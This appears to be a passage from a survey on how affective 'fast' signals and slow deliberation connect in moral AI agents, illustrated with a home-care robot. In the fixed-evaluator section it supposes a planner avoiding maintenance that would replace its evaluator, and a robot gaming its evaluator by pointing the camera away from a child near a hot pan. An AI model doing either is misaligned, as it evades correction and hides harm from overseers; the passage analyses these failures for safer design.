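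Wang and Uchibe compared four methods on a simulated wheeled robot in three mazes. The robot earned 5 points for reaching the goal and lost 0.5 for each collision.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| One learner that maximises total reward | Longest routes and most collisions |
| One learner with a smoother learning rule | Far fewer collisions, but long and cautious routes |
| Separate learners that meet only when choosing | Collisions fell fast early on, but varied a lot in the hardest maze |
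| Separate learners that influence each other's learning | Slightly slower start, then steadier collision rates and competitive routes |

The comparison slightly favours the new method because Wang and Uchibe tuned its settings for this study but took those of the two closest competing methods from earlier work. They also averaged only five runs per method.

The closer connection also caused a new failure. In a small grid world, the agent's preferences sometimes became fixed before it had learned much. It then rarely tried the alternatives, the punishment values failed to spread, and it took shortcuts close to obstacles. Mixing in 30% to 60% evenly spread preferences largely prevented this.

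A designer could avoid joining two layers by giving a single learner a large penalty for harm, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, point out that agents may still enter unsafe states if the penalty is too small and take longer to learn if it is too large. They propose an algorithm that estimates a suitable penalty while the agent learns its task.

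### Controlling how much to deliberate

An affective signal can control how much an agent deliberates without directly affecting which action it chooses. Broekens (2007), in *Affect and Learning*, built agents whose "affect" compares their recent average reward with their long-term average. An agent simulates only its most promising next move before acting when it is doing better than usual, and simulates more moves, up to all those it knows, when it is doing worse.

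Broekens tested the agents in two grid worlds that changed halfway through 500 trials. In one, roadblocks appeared in front of the food. In the other, a cue that had signalled food in one place began to signal it in another. Agents with affect found the food in about as few steps as agents that always simulated everything, with considerably less simulation. Broekens and Verbeek (2005), in *Simulation, emotion and information processing*, had reported a similar reduction in simulation in an earlier version.

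The result is less favourable to affect than it looks. Broekens also tried the opposite rule, in which agents simulated more when things went well, and in the roadblock world the number of steps differed by at most about 5%. He acknowledges that the benefit might come from the average amount of simulation rather than from affect. His original rule produced the most improvement per unit of simulation in the cue test. That shows it was efficient, but as with Scheutz's ratio of performance to cost, the most efficient method does not necessarily prevent the most harm.

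Broekens's rule would work badly for the home robot in both incidents. His short-term average covered 50 or 100 rewards, so a single near miss would hardly change it. If the designers made the average react faster, the sight of the running child would make the robot simulate more options just when it had the least time. When the client asks it to hide the missed dose, the robot might be doing well by its own measure because she is usually pleased with it, so it would think less about a request that needs careful thought. A better controller would use separate signals for how much is at stake and how much time is left.

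*Deliberative and Affective Reasoning* (Hoey, Sheikhbahaee and MacKinnon, 2019) proposes a social version of this trade-off. Its agents try to make interactions fit the feelings people in a culture share about social roles. Comforting a patient fits the shared feelings about nurses, for example, but mocking one does not. The agents combine this motive with ordinary cost-benefit calculation, and the balance depends on how unpredictable the situation is.

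Shared expectations about roles can help a robot act sensibly without working everything out, but they can also carry stereotypes. A robot that relied on them to handle the missed dose might assume that daughters look after their mothers and are entitled to know about their medicine, although this client may have good reasons for not involving her daughter. Hoey and colleagues give a high-level account of the model and argue that it is plausible and practical to compute, which leaves open how well it would handle a case like this.

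Francesca Rossi and her colleagues, several of them at IBM, designed SOFAI ("slow and fast AI") to put the decision to deliberate in a separate module. A fast solver proposes an answer based on past experience, along with its confidence in that answer. A "metacognitive" module then decides whether to accept the answer or call a slower solver, taking into account the time available and each solver's past performance. In tests where an agent had to cross a grid while respecting constraints, the researchers report that the combination made better decisions than either solver alone and used fewer resources. The fast solver need not be affective, since confidence in an answer is different from a sense that something is bad.

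This arrangement fails when the fast solver is confident and wrong. Suppose the fast solver makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and the module sends 60 of those mistakes and 90 of the correct answers to the slow solver, which is wrong 2% of the time. The slow solver handles only 15% of the decisions, and the total number of mistakes falls from 100 to 43. But 40 of those 43 are confident mistakes that never reached the slow solver. If all 40 involve the same kind of visitor or patient, that group suffers a serious injustice that the overall error rate doesn't show.

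Mahajan's agent becomes more fearful when outcomes surprise it, while Broekens's agent thinks more when outcomes disappoint it. A robot could combine these responses by slowing down, then using the extra time to think.

### Training one process with the other

Affect can shape what an agent learns without acting as a separate signal when the agent chooses. Zachary Lipton and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2016 and called it "intrinsic fear". They were concerned that once an agent learns to avoid a disaster and stops experiencing it, the agent gradually forgets the danger and repeats the disaster.

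Their remedy is a second network that learns to estimate the probability that a situation is only a few steps from a catastrophe. The designers train it on situations that came shortly before past disasters and on situations that did not. The agent then learns from a modified target:

target value = reward + γ × value of the best next action − λ × estimated danger

Here γ discounts the future and λ sets the strength of the fear. Suppose the immediate reward is 0, the best next action has a value of 10, γ is 0.99 and λ is 5. If the danger network estimates a 40% chance that disaster is close, the target falls from 9.9 to 7.9. The agent therefore learns that getting near the danger is bad even if no disaster followed this time. Lipton and colleagues reported fewer catastrophes in toy problems and some Atari games.

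The danger network needs examples of disasters, which a home robot must get from simulation. The penalty also applies to every situation that resembles the lead-up to an accident, including useful ones. If most simulated scalds begin with a child in the kitchen, the robot may learn to stay away from children instead of learning to carry pans more carefully.

Training can also run the other way, from slow reasoning to fast models. Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, proposes a deliberative system that generates, filters and weighs arguments from several ethical perspectives, and envisions using it to train faster models that can respond in real time. The system would learn a universal threshold for ruling out indefensible positions, partly from cases where following a principle led to a clearly wrong result. Within that threshold, it could weigh competing considerations differently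 in different cultures.

Yaacov's example is an elderly man with severe cognitive impairment who resists essential treatment and endangers people around him. Concern for consequences favours sedating him at once, respect for autonomy counts against forcing him, and concern for trust rules out harsh restraint. The proposed answer is minimal sedation, gentle physical guidance and reassurance. A faster model might learn to give such responses without working through the arguments each time.

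The proposal is a conceptual framework, so there is no evidence yet of how much a fast model would retain. Yaacov criticises other designs for applying weights learned in advance, because deliberation often reveals that the situation is different from how it first appeared. A fast model would have the same limitation. It might learn that minimal sedation is right for patients who resist treatment, and then recommend it for a man who is resisting because the nurse has brought the wrong drug. Yaacov can reply that the fast model is meant for cases where time is short, and that the full system should take over when it isn't, but the design would still need a way to recognise when a case needs more deliberation.

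Engineers could test a fast model by changing one morally important fact at a time. If the teacher changes its answer when the client withdraws her consent and the fast model does not, the fast model has learned the usual conclusion without the reason for it. They could also send a sample of each day's fast decisions to the teacher and retrain the fast model on any disagreements. This would catch errors that the teacher can recognise, but the fast model would still share the teacher's mistakes.

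### A fixed evaluator under a learned planner

A designer may want the agent to learn almost everything except what counts as bad. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun proposes an agent with a learned model of the world and a planner that searches for actions with the lowest predicted cost. Part of that cost comes from an "intrinsic cost" module, which plays the role of pain, hunger and similar drives. The designers build this module in, and learning cannot change it. A second module, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost.

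Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes the human brain in a similar way. In his account, a "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives and reactions. Most of the rest of the brain starts with almost no knowledge and learns within a person's lifetime. Some circuits there learn to predict how the Steering Subsystem will respond, which lets a person reject a bad idea before acting on it. Byrnes is interested in this arrangement because engineers might one day build an AI like it and would then have to choose its drives.

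Making the evaluator unchangeable prevents the planner from lowering its own standards. If stopping for children interfered with a robot's tasks, the easiest solution for the planner might be to change the evaluator so that harm to children no longer counted as bad. But a fixed evaluator also preserves its designers' mistakes. If they forgot to include steam burns, the robot will never learn from experience to count one as bad.

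A sensible compromise is to let authorised people, but not the agent, change the evaluator. This doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the planner scores every plan with its current evaluator, and a future in which engineers have replaced that evaluator may score badly. A capable planner could then favour plans that avoid maintenance. A similar conflict arises over shutdown in robots designed to preserve themselves.

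A planner can also exploit errors in the evaluator without changing it. Suppose the evaluator assigns a high penalty whenever the camera shows a child near a hot pan. The robot could reduce the penalty by moving the pan or by pointing the camera at the ceiling. A planner that searches many plans and picks the one with the best score could choose the ceiling without intending any deception.

The more plans a planner considers, the more likely it is to find a harmful one that the evaluator wrongly scores highly. Suppose 1 plan in 1,000 is harmful but gets a perfect score by mistake. A planner that considers 30 plans, about as many as Winfield's robot simulated at a time, has about a 3% chance of including one. A planner that considers 10,000 is almost certain to include one, and its perfect score will rank it first or tied for first. An evaluator that was good enough for the first planner could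 therefore be dangerous with the second.

Designers can restrict the search to plans similar to ones they have tested, or have several evaluators with different sensors score each plan and use the worst score. They also need to check the learned parts, because the built-in module relies on a detector to recognise a child and on the world model and the critic to evaluate the future. Much of what the robot treats as bad therefore depends on learning, even if the module never changes.

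### The five arrangements in the kitchen

The child running towards the pan puts each arrangement under a different kind of pressure.

| How the layers connect | What the robot does when the child runs in | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt or veto | A detector stops the wheels before the planner has finished | The sudden stop throws water forward, or the robot keeps stopping and starting |
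| Bias on values | Slowing down and turning away gain value compared with carrying on | The weight on fear is low because this kitchen has always been quiet |
| Control over deliberation | The danger makes the robot compare more ways of avoiding a collision | The child reaches the pan before the comparison ends |
| Training | The robot already drives slowly near the doorway because of simulated accidents | The child arrives on a scooter, which the simulations did not include |
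| Fixed evaluator | The planner looks for the movement with the lowest predicted cost | It finds one that hides the child from the camera |

A combined design would make several of these failures less likely. Training could make the robot slow down near doorways, so that it rarely had to make an emergency decision. A narrow veto could block movement towards the child, and the planner could choose among the remaining actions. For the missed dose, the veto would be of little use, and control over deliberation would matter much more.

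### When deliberation defends the first reaction

A robot may appear to deliberate when it is only finding reasons for what its fast layer already favours. Suppose the client's distress adds 5 points to the option of keeping her secret, and the arguments the robot can think of never change the balance between the options by more than 3. The robot could reason accurately about her daughter's interests, the risk of missing another dose and the importance of honesty, and still keep the secret every time.

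The fast layer can also influence which arguments come up. In LIDA's competition for attention, a strong feeling could keep objections to it from being attended to. Wang and Uchibe's grid-world agent had a simpler version of this problem. Its early preferences kept it from collecting the experience that would have corrected them.

Engineers can test whether a robot really deliberates by changing the signal and the facts separately. This is a better test than counting how often deliberation reverses the first reaction, because a low count might mean either that the reasoning is empty or that the first reactions are good. They could give the robot the same facts about the missed dose and artificially raise or lower its response to the client's distress. If the decision changes and the robot gives new reasons to match, the reasons are probably following the signal. They could then hold the signal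 steady and change a fact, for example by making the missed tablet a vitamin. A robot that really deliberates should respond to that change.

Distress is sometimes a good reason in itself, so a change in the signal should sometimes change the decision. When it does, the robot should include the distress among the reasons it gives.

### Which decisions people can audit

An interrupt leaves the clearest record. The robot can store the sensor reading, the threshold and the time, and an engineer can check whether the interrupt fired when it should have. The record doesn't show whether another action would have been better, because the interrupt fired before the robot compared its options.

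With a weighted sum, an engineer can recalculate the decision without the fear term to see whether fear changed the outcome. In the earlier example with ω at 0.5, the robot would have favoured carrying on if fear had been removed. But this explains only how the terms combined. The learned values in the sum may still be as hard to trace as any other cached value.

When a signal controls the amount of deliberation, the most important decision may be when to stop, and that decision leaves no arguments to review. The robot should record why it judged an answer good enough, how confident it was, and how much time it had left. Auditors could then look for groups of people whose cases rarely receive further deliberation.

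Training a fast model leaves much of the evidence for its recommendations outside the robot. To find out why the model recommends sedation, an auditor might have to examine the teacher's arguments and the training cases, and even those would not prove that the model learned the right lesson. A fixed evaluator is easier to inspect because people can read its rules and see how it scored the plans the robot rejected, but they would still need to test the world model that predicted each plan's effects.

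### Comparing designs by removing a layer

Researchers can extend Scheutz's comparisons to agents with two layers by removing one layer at a time and running every version on the same problems. The numbers below are invented to show why researchers need to test every combination of layers.

| Version of the robot | Scalds per 10,000 trips |
|---|---|
| No alarm and no planner | 50 |
| Alarm only | 20 |
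| Planner only | 15 |
| Alarm and planner | 14 |

On its own, the alarm prevents 30 scalds, but adding it to a robot that already has a planner prevents only one more. A study that tested the alarm alone would therefore greatly overstate its value to a robot that can also plan. Researchers should also assess urgent and slow problems separately, because an alarm that helps in the kitchen might make decisions about medicine worse, and an average would hide this.

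The timing of the layer's removal also matters. Researchers who switch off a fear signal after training learn how much it affects the agent's choices, but they have to leave it out from the start to learn how much it also affected what the agent learned. Lipton's danger network would seem useless by the first test because the trained agent doesn't use it to choose actions, even if it had prevented many accidents by shaping the agent's value estimates. In either test, researchers should spend as much effort tuning the reduced agent as the complete one. Otherwise, they may mistake the effect of better tuning for a benefit of the extra layer.

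Researchers also need test problems that measure moral behaviour rather than points or survival. *MoralityGym* (2026) is a benchmark that turns trolley-like dilemmas into simulated environments where an agent acts step by step. It ranks moral norms and scores how well the agent follows them separately from how well it completes its task. Separate scores would let researchers detect a layer that makes an agent more successful but less moral. *MoralityGym* reports that existing methods for safe reinforcement learning had important limitations on these problems.

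Step-by-step environments normally wait for the agent to choose its next action. A planner that thinks for two seconds therefore faces the same scene as an alarm that responds in 50 milliseconds, so these environments don't test the main argument for a fast layer. Researchers could fix this by letting the simulation run while the agent computes. If each step represented a tenth of a second, the trolley would move for 20 steps before the slow planner acted.
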